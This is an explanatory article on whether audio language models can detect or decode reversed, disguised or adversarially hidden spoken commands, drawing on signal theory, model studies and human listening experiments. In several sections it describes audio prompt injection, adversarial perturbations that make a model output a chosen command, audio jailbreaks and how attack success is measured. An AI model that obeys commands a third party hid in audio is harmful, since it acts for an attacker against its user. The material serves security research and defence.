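# Do audio language models recognise reversed, disguised or hidden spoken commands?

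## How audio models take in speech, and what counts as a disguised command

An audio language model is a language model that takes sound as input and replies in text or speech. Examples include Qwen2-Audio, Ultravox and Google's Gemini models. People use them to transcribe meetings, ask questions about recordings and run voice assistants, some of which can operate other software or devices. Anyone who can get a sound to the microphone of such a system can try to give it a command, including one that nobody in the room would recognise as a command. A disguised command is a spoken command that someone has altered to make it hard for people, filters or both to recognise.

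Someone can disguise a spoken command, such as "turn on the kitchen light", by playing a recording of it backwards, speeding it up until it sounds like a chirp, or burying it in music. An attacker can also take a different recording, such as a weather report, and add an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to the sound computed to make a model produce a chosen output. People still hear a weather report, but if the attack works, the model outputs the kitchen command.

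The weather report differs from the reversed, sped-up and buried versions, which contain the spoken words in some form that a good enough listener could in principle recover. Nobody spoke the kitchen command in the weather report, so a model that outputs it has made a mistake that someone designed the audio to cause.

Who gives a command is separate from how it sounds. A user may play a reversed recording to an assistant for fun, and a stranger on television may say the kitchen command clearly. Security researchers call it audio prompt injection when a model obeys an instruction that a third party put into the audio as if its user had given it.

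### From waveform to language model

A microphone turns sound into a voltage, and hardware measures that voltage thousands of times a second. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, describe the classic next steps, in which software cuts the measurements into short overlapping frames, works out the frequency content of each frame, and identifies words from those features.

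OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper follows the same steps, with a neural network at the end. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), Radford, Kim and colleagues resample all audio to 16,000 measurements a second and take a 25-millisecond frame every 10 milliseconds, so each frame covers 400 measurements and shares 240 with the next. For each frame, they compute the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands, which are closer together at low pitches, roughly matching human hearing. If the kitchen command lasts two seconds, it becomes a grid of about 200 columns of 80 numbers, called a spectrogram. The spectrogram records the strength of each band but not the exact alignment of the waves within each frame, so frame length matters a lot for reversed speech.

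Whisper's encoder turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, and its decoder writes text from them, one piece at a time. The decoder also conditions on the text it has already written, so it works as a kind of language model and can produce fluent words that are not in the audio. Radford and colleagues saw this early on, when their models tended to write plausible but nearly always wrong names for the speakers because so many transcripts on the internet include names. Further training on transcripts without speaker names fixed this. Text that does not come from the audio is called a hallucinated transcript, and it can make a model appear to have decoded disguised speech.

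Most audio language models pair an encoder of this type with a full language model. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Auditory Intelligence*, describe the usual three parts as an audio encoder, an adapter and a language model. The adapter reshapes the encoder's output so the language model can process it alongside text. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), a recent example, the encoder starts from Whisper's, works on 128 bands instead of 80, and passes on 25 vectors a second, so the two-second kitchen command reaches the language model as about 50 vectors. Other designs convert the sound into discrete audio tokens from a fixed vocabulary. According to Wang and colleagues, continuous vectors preserve more acoustic detail, while tokens suit models that also generate sound.

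One exception is the 12-billion-parameter model described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which uses no audio encoder and no spectrogram. It cuts the raw waveform into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 measurements and maps each chunk straight into the language model with a single linear step. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) points out that the language model's own 48 layers then have to do much of the work of turning sound into language. The two smallest Gemma 4 models still have a conventional encoder.

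Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, tested what those layers do. They gave Gemma 4 12B the same 1,000 utterances with different surrounding prompts and pictures, and compared the internal representations of the audio. The representations barely changed through the first 12 layers, with similarity well above 0.9 (1 is a match). The surrounding text and images began to affect them only after that, so the model seems to have developed something like an encoder by itself. However, its input still differs from that of a model with Whisper's front end. A raw chunk preserves the order of events inside it, so a finding about reversed speech in a model with Whisper's front end may not carry over.

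### Cascaded and end-to-end systems

In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and a text-only language model receives only the transcript. If the recogniser cannot make out the reversed kitchen command, the command is lost. If it can, the language model gets the same five or six words as it would from plain speech, with no sign that they were disguised. An end-to-end system processes the sound itself with no transcript in between, so it could detect that something was strange about the recording.

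Whether end-to-end models use that chance is another matter. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, frames the issue with a quantity he calls the acoustic surplus. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the correct answer to some task. Writing I for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another, the surplus is

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

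When a transcript holds everything a task needs, an end-to-end model should behave just like a cascade built on the same language model, down to making the same mistakes. Billa tested this by comparing three open models with cascades that paired Whisper with each model's own language model. Ultravox behaved very nearly like its cascade. When sorting news stories by topic, the two had an agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed with its cascade much less. Billa also found the words of the transcript emerging in the hidden states of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, and his erasure tests indicated that the models needed that text to do the tasks.

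In the kitchen light example, the transcript is enough to work out which device to switch on, so the surplus is about zero. The transcript is almost no help in deciding whether the user said the command, in a form the user could hear, because nearly all of that information is in the sound. A model with access to the audio does not necessarily use it well. Billa did not test disguised commands, but in his test of emotion recognition, where the sound should also matter, the three open end-to-end models scored between 30.2% and 43.6%, against 51.8% for his strongest cascade.

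Studies disagree on whether noise harms cascades or end-to-end models more. When Billa added a babble of voices as loud as the speech, his strongest cascade lost between 0.5% and 4.2% accuracy, while the end-to-end models lost between 3.9% and 12.7% on two of the tasks. In contrast, *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports that the end-to-end model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B beat an approximately matched cascade at every noise level, and that the gap grew when the noise was severe. The two studies differ in language, task and models, and the Korean comparison includes only one end-to-end model, so neither design has a proven advantage on distorted speech.

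### Noticing, transcribing, understanding, acting

The word "recognise" is too vague for testing. Given the command to switch on the kitchen light, a model might detect speech, transcribe the words, interpret them as a command, or switch on the light. Any of the first three can happen without the next.

When a command is played backwards, a model may reply that a person is talking in an unfamiliar language. It has detected speech but recognised no words. Whisper has a separate output for speech detection, because Radford and colleagues trained it to produce a special marker when a segment contains no speech. Models can also fail to detect ordinary speech. In *LLM can Read Spectrogram*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma 4 12B on noisy meeting recordings, and it frequently refused or answered that it detected no speech. Its word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by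 the number of words spoken) was 131.5%, against about 16% for Whisper. The rate can pass 100% because added words count. If that model answers "no speech detected" to a reversed command, the tester has learned very little about reversal.

A model can also transcribe the words without acting on them, as Whisper always does. An audio language model should sometimes do the same. If a user asks for the lyrics of a song in which someone has hidden the kitchen command, the model should include the command in the transcript and leave the kitchen lights off.

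Models fairly often understand a command without acting on it. The model may have no connection to the lights, or its operator may require confirmation first. It may also have detected that the voice came from the television.

A model can fail at one of these stages and still succeed at a later one. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) compared an end-to-end model with a cascade in noise and found that the end-to-end model could often recover the intended task even where the recogniser's transcript was badly corrupted. In one example it correctly identified the kind of request but put "rock" where the speaker had asked for rap. The equivalent here would be a model that recognises a request to turn on a light but wrongly picks the bedroom.

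A voice assistant can respond even when nobody has given a command. Li and colleagues describe Siri activating and starting to transcribe because somebody nearby said "Are you serious?" So a light coming on is weak evidence that the model decoded anything, especially if the model had been told in advance that the request would be about lights.

### Two meanings of robustness

"Robust" is similarly ambiguous. Speech engineers use it for a system that still understands people when the audio is bad, while security researchers use it for one that does not do what an attacker wants. If an attacker hides the kitchen command in music, a system that makes out the words and turns on the light is robust in the first sense but not the second.

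Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, showed that a speech model's performance in ordinary noise is a poor predictor of its performance under attack. They compared Whisper, which was trained on a huge and varied dataset, with a model of similar size and similar accuracy on clean speech but far less training data. Whisper's training data helped a great deal with noise but hardly at all with the attack. Under random noise as strong as the speech, the small multilingual Whisper model had a word error rate of 52.0% and the comparison model 89.1%. Under adversarial perturbations with about three thousand times less energy than the speech, the rates were 75.4% and 75.9%.

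Even this only tests whether a model transcribes correctly. Refusing a command that the user did not give, or could not hear, takes more than transcription. A model could transcribe the reversed kitchen command perfectly, and the right response might still be to do nothing. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (2025) found that models with stronger safety alignment tended to resist injected commands more, while models that were better at following instructions tended to resist them less. Models that follow instructions well may do so regardless of who gives them.

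A model that cannot make out reversed speech cannot obey a reversed command. Every disguise a model learns to decode therefore improves its score on understanding distorted speech, but may also give an attacker another way to send it commands. The injection study does not establish this risk, because it measured whether models followed instructions, not whether they could decode disguises, and its results varied by model and scenario.

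The conflict is also avoidable, since a model that decodes the command and detects that it was reversed could ask the user before changing the light. That requires attention to the sound as well as the words, which Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) found lacking in the 14 audio models they benchmarked in *AudioTrust*. They describe a tendency towards "over-textualization", where models reason from a correct transcript but neglect the acoustic cues around it. The newest Google model they tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so later models may do better. The benchmark scores robustness to noise separately from safety and from authentication (telling a genuine speaker from an impostor), which seems right.

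### How researchers describe an attack

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can access. In a white-box test, the attacker has access to the model's internals. Olivier and Raj worked this way, which is realistic for a model like Whisper that anyone can download. In a black-box test, the attacker can only send in audio and see the output, which is closer to the situation of a stranger attacking a commercial assistant.

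An over-the-air test plays the sound through a loudspeaker and records it with a microphone, so the room, the distance and the equipment can all spoil the attack. Olivier and Raj fed in files directly, so their results are evidence only about attacks on files, and they said that their attacks would not yet work over the air as people speak.

The usual headline number is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, define it for harmful requests as

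$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\tilde{x}_i, M(\tilde{x}_i))$$

Here n is the number of requests, x̃ᵢ is one request after the attacker has altered it, M is the model, and E is a scorer that gives 1 for an unsafe response and 0 otherwise. The success rate depends heavily on how E defines success. For their targeted attacks, Olivier and Raj counted a success only if Whisper wrote the attacker's chosen sentence exactly and the perturbation stayed quiet enough. Feng and colleagues use a language model to judge the response, and for some attacks they try many versions of a request and count a success if any of them gets through. A 50% success rate would therefore describe transcription in the first study and the model's responses to requests, possibly after many tries, in the second.

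Feng and colleagues also report a benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a system turns down. This figure is necessary alongside the attack success rate, because a system that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero.

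## What signal theory predicts about reversed speech

"Backwards speech" can mean several things, and a model that copes with one may fail at another. *Neurocognitive signatures of phonemic sequencing in expert backward speakers* (Torres-Prioris, López-Barroso et al., 2020) uses the sentence "basket is fun" to illustrate three ways a person can talk backwards. The speaker can reverse all the phonemes, the individual speech sounds that distinguish one word from another, which gives "nuf si teksab". Reversing the phonemes within each word but keeping the word order gives "teksab si nuf", and reversing only the word order gives "fun is basket". Reversing letters gives a different result from reversing phonemes, because spelling and sound do not match. *Back in time* (Scharinger, 2026), a review of research on reversed speech, gives the example of "laughter", which becomes "rethgual" by letters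 and "retfal" by sounds.

In all these cases, somebody still pronounces the result forwards, so it consists of ordinary speech sounds. Playing a recording backwards changes the sounds themselves. Software does this by reversing the order of the thousands of measurements that make up the recording. In whole reversal, the software reverses a complete utterance. In local reversal, it cuts the utterance into short segments and reverses each one, but keeps the segments in their original order.

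### Why a reversed recording is not its phonemes in reverse order

Many phonemes change as they are spoken, so they sound different in reverse. The vowel in "eye" is a diphthong, which glides roughly from "ah" to "ee". Reversed, it sounds more like "yah". A stop consonant such as t or k begins with the mouth closed and almost no sound. Then the closure bursts open, a short breath may follow, and the vowel starts. In the reversed recording, the vowel comes first, followed by any breath, the burst and the near-silence.

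*Perceptual restoration of locally time-reversed speech* (Ishida, 2021) lists other features that run backwards in a reversed segment. Formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that appear as bands of strong frequencies in a spectrogram, fall where they used to rise. The voice also no longer fades naturally from the start of a sound to its end. Reversing a whole recording has the same effects on a larger scale. Real speech tends to have fast onsets and long decays, as *The Concise Language Paradigm (CLaP)* points out, so reversing it produces sequences that never occur in real speech.

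Speakers also pronounce the same phoneme differently depending on its position in a word, producing variants called allophones. English speakers put a puff of air after the t in "tab", but usually not after the t in "bat". Someone who reverses the phonemes of "tab" says "bat" with a normal final t, but a recording of "tab" played backwards ends with a puff of air followed by a burst, unlike a normally spoken "bat".

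Some sounds remain fairly recognisable when reversed. Scharinger notes that vowels stay comprehensible in wholly reversed recordings because they have long steady stretches, and Ishida describes fricatives (hissing sounds such as s) as having relatively symmetric waveforms. A model trained on ordinary speech might therefore recognise scattered vowels and fricatives in a reversed command and build a fluent but wrong sentence around them.

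### What reversal does to a single frame

A recogniser's first step hides any change of direction that fits inside one frame. Whisper's 25-millisecond frame contains N = 400 measurements, which can be written x[0] to x[N−1]. Software finds their frequency content with the discrete Fourier transform:

$$X[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

Each X[k] is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of one frequency in the frame, and its angle, called the phase, gives the alignment of that wave. Reversing the frame produces y[n] = x[N−1−n]. Substituting m = N−1−n gives

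$$Y[k] = \sum_{m=0}^{N-1} x[m]\, e^{-2\pi i k (N-1-m)/N} = e^{2\pi i k/N} \sum_{m=0}^{N-1} x[m]\, e^{2\pi i k m/N} = e^{2\pi i k/N}\, \overline{X[k]}$$

In the last step, flipping the sign of the exponent turns X[k] into its complex conjugate, which is the same number with its imaginary part negated, because sound measurements are real numbers. A number and its conjugate have the same magnitude, and the factor in front has magnitude 1, so |Y[k]| = |X[k]| at every frequency and only the phase changes. The derivation combines the time-reversal, shift and real-signal properties that Selesnick proves in his lecture notes *Properties of the DFT*.

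Four measurements are enough to check by hand that reversing a frame preserves the magnitudes of its Fourier transform. The frame [1, 2, 3, 4] has the transform 10, −2+2i, −2, −2−2i, and its reversal [4, 3, 2, 1] has the transform 10, 2−2i, 2, 2+2i. Both have magnitudes 10, 2.83, 2 and 2.83. Most other reorderings change the magnitudes, such as [1, 3, 2, 4], which gives 10, 1.41, 4 and 1.41.

Whisper squares the magnitude at each frequency, adds up the squares in each band using fixed weights, and takes the logarithm of the total (*A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR*, 2026). None of these steps uses the phase, so a frame and its reversal produce the same 80 numbers. The same is true of audio language models that use Whisper's front end, such as *Au-M-ol* (2026), a medical model with the same frames and bands.

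There is a condition, which is that the window must be symmetric. A window is a curve that software multiplies each frame by to fade out its edges, and a lopsided one would weight the beginning of a frame differently from the end. Whisper uses a Hann window, which is a symmetric hump. (Some software versions are off-centre by half a measurement, which hardly matters in a frame of 400.)

Gemma 4 12B doesn't use a spectrogram, so it lacks this protection. It may have learned to ignore whether a chunk runs forwards or backwards, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

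### Local reversal

Suppose someone cuts an utterance into segments of S milliseconds and reverses each one in place. A 25-millisecond frame that lies entirely inside one segment has the same magnitudes as the original frame at the mirror-image position in that segment, which can be up to S − 25 milliseconds away. A frame that overlaps a boundary contains parts of two reversed segments, so the derivation does not apply to it. For segments longer than a frame, on average (S − 25)/S of the frames avoid a boundary.

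| Length of reversed segment | Frames that avoid a boundary, on average | Furthest such a frame has moved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | none | – |
| 25 ms | almost none | 0 ms |
| 50 ms | 50% | 25 ms |
| 100 ms | 75% | 75 ms |
| 3 seconds (whole utterance) | 99% | almost 3 seconds |

When speech is reversed in 25-millisecond segments, almost every Whisper frame overlaps a segment boundary, so the derivation's exact result covers hardly any of them. The argument for expecting little damage is therefore weaker. No sound moves by more than 25 milliseconds, most speech changes only slightly in that time, and the Hann window gives little weight to a boundary near the edge of a frame.

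At 100 milliseconds, by contrast, most frames are intact, but some are 75 milliseconds from their original positions. Scharinger gives the usual length of fricatives and stops as 40 to 70 milliseconds, so a consonant can end up on the wrong side of its vowel.

Reversing speech in very short segments can add clicks. With 100-millisecond segments, the first segment plays from 100 back to 0, and the next starts at 200. Ishida explains that this joins two pieces of sound that were not neighbours, and the jump produces a click. *Temporal Resolution Needed for Auditory Communication* shows these clicks as vertical lines in a spectrogram, where the abrupt edges spread energy across the frequencies. The lines disappeared when the researchers faded each segment in and out over 5 milliseconds. However, *Perceptual Restoration of Temporally Distorted Speech in L1 vs. L2* compared the power spectrum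 around the joins with that of the original speech in 18 sentences, and found a significant difference only under some conditions.

When speech is reversed in 5-millisecond segments, every Whisper frame contains at least four joins between segments. Shorter segments therefore don't always make reversed speech easier to recognise. In *Data Augmentation with Locally-Time Reversed Speech for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Ng and Lee, 2021), recognisers made more errors with 5-millisecond segments than with segments of 15 to 30 milliseconds.

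People can also follow speech that has been reversed in 20- or 40-millisecond segments, according to *Intelligibility of locally time-reversed speech*. The derivation is about a spectrogram with fixed frames, not human hearing, so it doesn't show that people do this in the same way.

### Whole reversal

Whisper takes a frame every 10 milliseconds, so a three-second command gives about 300 frames. Played backwards, the command gives nearly the same frames in the opposite order, though they may start up to 5 milliseconds away from where they started in the original. Reversing the whole command adds no joins in the middle of the speech, so any errors can't be caused by clicks at joins.

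Each frame of reversed speech looks like ordinary speech, but the frames are in the wrong order. A stop consonant of 40 to 70 milliseconds spans several frames, so reversal puts its breath before its burst. The first layers of Whisper's network combine neighbouring frames, as *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) describes, so a rising formant and a falling one give the network different input from the start. Ordinary training data rarely contains such reversed sequences. Some songs on the internet have reversed vocals, but a recogniser would learn to decode them only if the transcripts gave the words as originally sung.

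At least one speech model represents forward and backward speech differently. *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024) compared several models' internal representations of the same recordings played forward and backward. A two-dimensional plot of the representations from Wav2Vec2, a model that works from the raw waveform, showed two main clusters, one for each direction. This is encouraging for detecting reversed commands, but it does not show that the model could report the direction if asked, let alone recover the words.

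### Lost information or missing training?

Reversing a whole recording destroys no information, since reversing it again restores the original exactly. Whisper's spectrogram of the reversed recording can also be reversed, column by column, to give something very close to the spectrogram of normal speech. The spectrogram omits phase, but Whisper transcribes normal speech well without it. A reversed recording therefore still contains the words, even if Whisper fails to transcribe them.

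*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) gives a formal version of this point for text. It shows that the entropy rate of a language is the same when the text runs backwards. The entropy rate is the average unpredictability of each new token (a word or piece of a word) given the ones before it, and it limits how well any model can predict text. A perfect predictor would therefore do equally well in both directions. The result is purely theoretical and does not show how much training a real model would need.

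Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, trained Llama2-7B on forward or reversed text in English, German, Korean and Arabic. To reverse a text, they reversed the order of the tokens in whole paragraphs or documents, leaving each token intact. When they started from the publicly released model, which had learned from forward text, its loss (a measure of prediction error) on reversed text was high at first, then fell rapidly within a few training steps but stayed above the loss on forward text. When they started from random parameters instead, the two loss curves were almost identical. In a further test of the models trained from scratch, over half of the texts were easier to predict in reverse.

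Yu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models "cannot understand such inputs", which goes further than the evidence. High loss means that the model predicts reversed text badly, but they did not test whether it could answer questions about a reversed passage. *ReverseEOL* (2026) later used ordinary pretrained models to turn reversed text into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), adding only the word "reversed" to the prompt. These embeddings improved results on tests of whether two sentences mean similar things, so the models clearly extracted some information from the reversed text, although judging similarity is easier than following an instruction. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and stronger models may cope better.

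Other studies do find that models learn slightly less well backwards. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, report a subtle but very consistent difference between predicting the next token and predicting the previous one. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained versions of GPT-2 on neuroscience papers and found that the backward models were consistently worse at prediction but did about as well as the forward models on a neuroscience benchmark. Some of these comparisons may be unfair. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that researchers who rebuild the tokeniser (the component that cuts text into tokens) on reversed text are comparing two different sequences rather than one sequence in two directions. Yu and colleagues avoided that problem by reversing the original tokens. Training in reverse also works at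 a larger scale. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained models of 2 and 7 billion parameters entirely from right to left on 435 billion tokens, and report that the models developed useful abilities of their own.

This evidence supports a lack of training as the main obstacle, but only by analogy. Reversing a text keeps its tokens intact, and the model already knows them, whereas reversing a recording also reverses the consonants and diphthongs, leaving no intact units longer than a frame. The tasks also differ, because the text models read backwards text and predicted more of it, while a recogniser would have to turn backwards sound into forwards text.

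The closest claim about sound is an old one about people. Scharinger reports that Meyer-Eppler transcribed reversed German phonetically and concluded that people might be able to learn reversed speech like any foreign language. Meyer-Eppler based this on examining the sounds and did not train anyone. Ng and Lee trained recognisers on locally reversed speech, and they cite earlier work that used time-reversed speech to train a model for cleaning up recordings. Neither study shows whether a recogniser can learn to transcribe wholly reversed speech.

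### Predictions

For local reversal, a recogniser with a front end like Whisper's should do best when the segments are about as long as a frame. Errors should rise as the segments grow from 50 to 100 milliseconds and consonants move past neighbouring sounds. Errors should also rise when the segments are very short, as Ng and Lee have already found. If clicks where the segments join cause those extra errors, smoothing the joins should remove many of them, though a test of this would need to apply the same smoothing to forward speech for comparison. A model that takes in the raw waveform may do worse than Whisper at 25 milliseconds, unless it has learned to ignore direction within short stretches.

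When a whole recording is reversed, a recogniser not trained on reversed speech should get nearly all the words wrong, though it should often still detect that someone is speaking. Most of the words it gets right should be short ones or lucky guesses. Reversing the file again should restore its normal accuracy. If a model correctly transcribes new reversed sentences without any hint about their content, either its training included more reversed speech than expected or it can undo the reversal itself.

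A recogniser trained on reversed recordings with normal transcripts should improve quickly and get close to its accuracy on forward speech, even for speakers and sentences outside the training data. The text studies suggest that a small gap could remain, especially if the model first learned from forward speech alone. Whisper should be able to handle the reversed word order, because its decoder can use the whole recording at every step and so could take the first word of the transcript from the end of the audio. If accuracy stays low after plenty of this training, a lack of training is not the whole explanation, and backwards consonants may be harder to learn.

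## Listening tests: what people hear in reversed and "unintelligible" speech

Calling a command "disguised" or "hidden" implies that people would not recognise it. Researchers can't test that claim with a spectrogram, so they have to play the sound to listeners and ask about it. The answers depend heavily on the question, because someone who cannot write down one word of a recording may still be able to tell that it contains speech, or which of two words should come next.

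### The backmasking scare

In the early 1980s, some American preachers claimed that rock bands, or Satan, had put backward messages into popular records. They worried mainly that people who played the records normally would take in the messages unconsciously and turn to drugs and loose living. Vokey and Read, in *Subliminal Messages* (1985), describe a pastor's seminar in their Canadian city that ended in a mass record-smashing. Arkansas legislators passed a bill requiring warning labels, but the state senate later defeated it. California's legislature passed a bill that let people sue distributors who did not disclose backward messages.

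The preachers were in effect claiming that people can unconsciously decode speech played entirely backward. The psychologists Vokey and Read found no research on whether anyone could understand backward speech, so they played reversed recordings to 65 students and asked them questions. The students could answer some questions from the sound of the voice alone, but others required them to understand what was said.

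| Question about the reversed recording | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Is the speaker male or female? | 98.9% | 50% |
| Did the same man speak both passages? | 78.5% | 50% |
| Is it English, French or German? | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Did the sentence contain this word? | 55.8% | 50% |
| Is it a question or a statement? | 52.1% | 50% |
| Do these two sentences mean the same? | 44.8% | 50% |
| Would the sentence make sense forwards? | 45.2% | 50% |
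| Is it a nursery rhyme, Christian, satanic, pornographic or an advertisement? | 19.4% | 20% |

The students judged the speaker's sex and the type of sentence from the same recordings at the same time, so poor audio or boredom cannot explain the drop from 98.9% to 52.1%. They beat chance on only one test of content, picking out a word, and by less than six percentage points. Their estimates of how many words a sentence contained followed the number of syllables more closely than the number of words, as if they were counting breaks in the sound.

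The two scores of about 45% are odd because both were significantly worse than guessing, and Vokey and Read do not explain them. In the sentence pairs with the same meaning, one sentence was active and the other passive, so the two sounded different. If the pairs with different meanings happened to sound more alike, students who judged by sound would have scored below chance.

Vokey and Read also tested for unconscious influence, using words that sound alike but are spelled differently. Students heard backward sentences such as "A saxophone is a reed instrument" and then took a spelling test that included "reed", which people would normally write as "read". Earlier research had shown that hearing such sentences forward makes people more likely to use the rarer spelling, even when they don't remember hearing the word. Hearing them backward had no effect on the students' spelling.

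Begg, Needham and Bookbinder (1993), in *Do backward messages unconsciously affect listeners?*, reached the same conclusion using a different method. They played statements backwards to 39 students and forwards to 33 others, then tested everyone's memory using backward recordings. Only the students who had heard the statements backwards could tell old recordings from new ones. The students then read the statements in print and rated how likely each was to be true. Those who had heard them forwards rated more of the old ones true, which showed that they had retained the meaning. Those who had heard them backwards did not, even though they remembered the sounds.

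Nobody in these experiments had practised listening to reversed speech, so they don't rule out that people could learn it.

### Recognising the sounds but not the words

Trained listeners can make out a surprising amount of a reversed recording. In *2010, a speech oddity*, Pellegrino, Ferragne and Meunier (2010) gave four expert phoneticians 47 wholly reversed recordings and asked them to write down the exact sounds. The recordings were of made-up words that follow the sound patterns of French, so the experts could not guess from vocabulary. They did not know what language they were hearing and could replay each recording as often as they liked.

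The experts wrote down exactly the original sounds in reverse order for more than a quarter of the recordings. All four heard a reversed "mif" as "fim". They assigned 66.9% of the individual sounds to the right broad class, such as fricative or vowel. The figure was 93.3% for unvoiced fricatives (such as s and f) and 88.6% for ordinary vowels, but only 9.4% for unvoiced stops (p, t and k). They also heard sounds that nobody had spoken. All four heard a reversed "sat" as "snas", because the vowel's usual gradual fade became a gradual rise from silence, which sounded like an n.

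This matches what signal theory predicts about which sounds survive reversal. It also fits the students' failure to understand anything, since recognising an f or an "ah" is not enough to recognise a word. A phonetician could perhaps write down a reversed command and read it from right to left, but "turn on the kitchen light" contains three unvoiced stops, which the experts nearly always got wrong. The sample was small, and the experts worked on single syllables, sometimes with a short vowel at the end. A whole sentence at normal speed would be harder, although real words would give them more clues.

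### Hearing what one expects

The preachers and their congregations heard messages in reversed records. Vokey and Read suspected that the listeners were supplying the messages themselves, and tested this with readings of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem *Jabberwocky* and the 23rd Psalm, played backward. They listened creatively and found six phrases in each passage that the sounds could pass for, including "I saw Satan" in *Jabberwocky*. They asked the students to listen for all 12 phrases in both passages. The students agreed with Vokey and Read about which phrases were in which passage 84.6% of the time.

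So a phrase has to fit the sounds for listeners to hear it, and students mostly rejected the phrases that belonged to the other passage. But they rarely found the phrases by themselves. After students had listened to *Jabberwocky* five times for other phrases, Vokey and Read asked them to listen for a new one that did fit. About 83% heard it, and 81.5% of those said they had not noticed it before. Greenwald, the pastor who held the seminar, always told his audience what they were about to hear before he played a record.

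People who make disguised commands are bad judges of how well they are hidden, because they know the words. So is anyone who reads the caption of an online demonstration before pressing play. Knowing the words in advance can also distort formal experiments. The best-known early test of local reversal, by Saberi and Perrott (1999), used one sentence and seven listeners. They read the sentence before hearing it and rating how intelligible it was. According to *Perceptual Restoration of Temporally Distorted Speech in L1 vs. L2*, their ratings fell by half only when the reversed segments reached 130 milliseconds. When later researchers asked people to write down sentences they had not seen, performance fell by half at about 60 milliseconds.

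### How much local reversal people can follow

The most thorough comparison across languages is *Intelligibility of locally time-reversed speech*, in which Ueda and colleagues tested 117 native speakers of American English, German, Japanese and Mandarin Chinese. They reversed sentences in segments of various lengths, asked listeners to report them, and counted the correct syllables, or morae (similar but shorter units) in Japanese. They wanted to know whether people tolerate reversed segments of 20 or 40 milliseconds equally well in every language. Japanese might remain the most intelligible, because vowels survive reversal well and take up more of a Japanese sentence than of an English or German one.

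In all four languages that Ueda and colleagues tested, listeners understood almost everything when the reversed segments were shorter than 45 milliseconds, but comprehension fell steeply as the segments got longer. Listeners got half the syllables right when segments were 66 to 82 milliseconds long, depending on the language. Much of that spread came from how fast the speakers talked, because a fast talker fits more sounds into each segment. Correcting for speed narrowed the range to between 63 and 71 milliseconds.

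The limit of about 45 milliseconds is not far from the length of a Whisper frame, but human performance also depends on knowing the language. In *Perceptual Restoration of Temporally Distorted Speech in L1 vs. L2*, 30 native English speakers and 30 Japanese speakers with lower-intermediate English wrote down very simple English sentences. With 30-millisecond segments, the native speakers got 95% of the words right and the Japanese speakers 40%. At 50 milliseconds the scores were 64% and 20%, and at 110 milliseconds they were 23% and 10%. Both groups heard the same sounds, so the native speakers must have been using their knowledge of English to repair them. (The Japanese speakers would have missed some words in normal English too, so not all of the gap is due to reversal.)

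In 2025, Ishida, Takayuki Arai and Makio Kashino measured more directly how much vocabulary helps listeners. They took Japanese words such as "kakutoku" ("acquire") and changed one consonant to make pseudowords such as "kaputoku". Thirty native speakers heard a locally reversed item in a man's voice, then a normal one in a woman's voice, and judged whether the two people had said the same thing. The researchers scored them with d′, which measures how well someone tells two things apart. Pure guessing scores 0, and the researchers treated anything below 0.5 as roughly chance.

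For items full of stops, listeners did much better when they knew the word. With 100-millisecond segments, d′ was 0.67 for real words and −0.27 for pseudowords. Real words stayed above 0.5 up to 160 milliseconds, while pseudowords never reached it. Items full of fricatives were much easier, with d′ at 100 milliseconds of 1.97 for real words and 1.27 for pseudowords. Both were still above 0.5 at 200 milliseconds, but real words no longer had an advantage.

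These results seem to contradict the studies in which sentences became unintelligible at around 100 milliseconds. The task probably explains a lot of the difference, since Ishida's listeners heard a clear version straight after each distorted one and only had to compare the two. The Japanese words may also be unusually robust because they consist entirely of consonant-vowel pairs. Ishida reports that they are more intelligible than English words under the same distortion, but Ueda and colleagues did not find this difference between languages in sentences. Spoken commands use real, familiar words, so tests on nonsense syllables would underestimate how well people recognise them.

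### Garbled commands that people partly understand

*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini and colleagues, 2016) described garbled synthetic commands that a speech recogniser could transcribe but people could not. It reported that none of the listeners transcribed the most heavily disguised kind, and that they did not believe it was speech. In *Can you hear me now?* (2020), Lepori and Firestone suspected that transcription was too hard a test. They made new commands by the same method, choosing the version that was supposed to be hardest for people to understand, and asked listeners easier questions.

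The five experiments each had 100 participants, recruited online, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. About 77% of participants passed the checks on attention and sound quality, and the results remained significant when everyone was included. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

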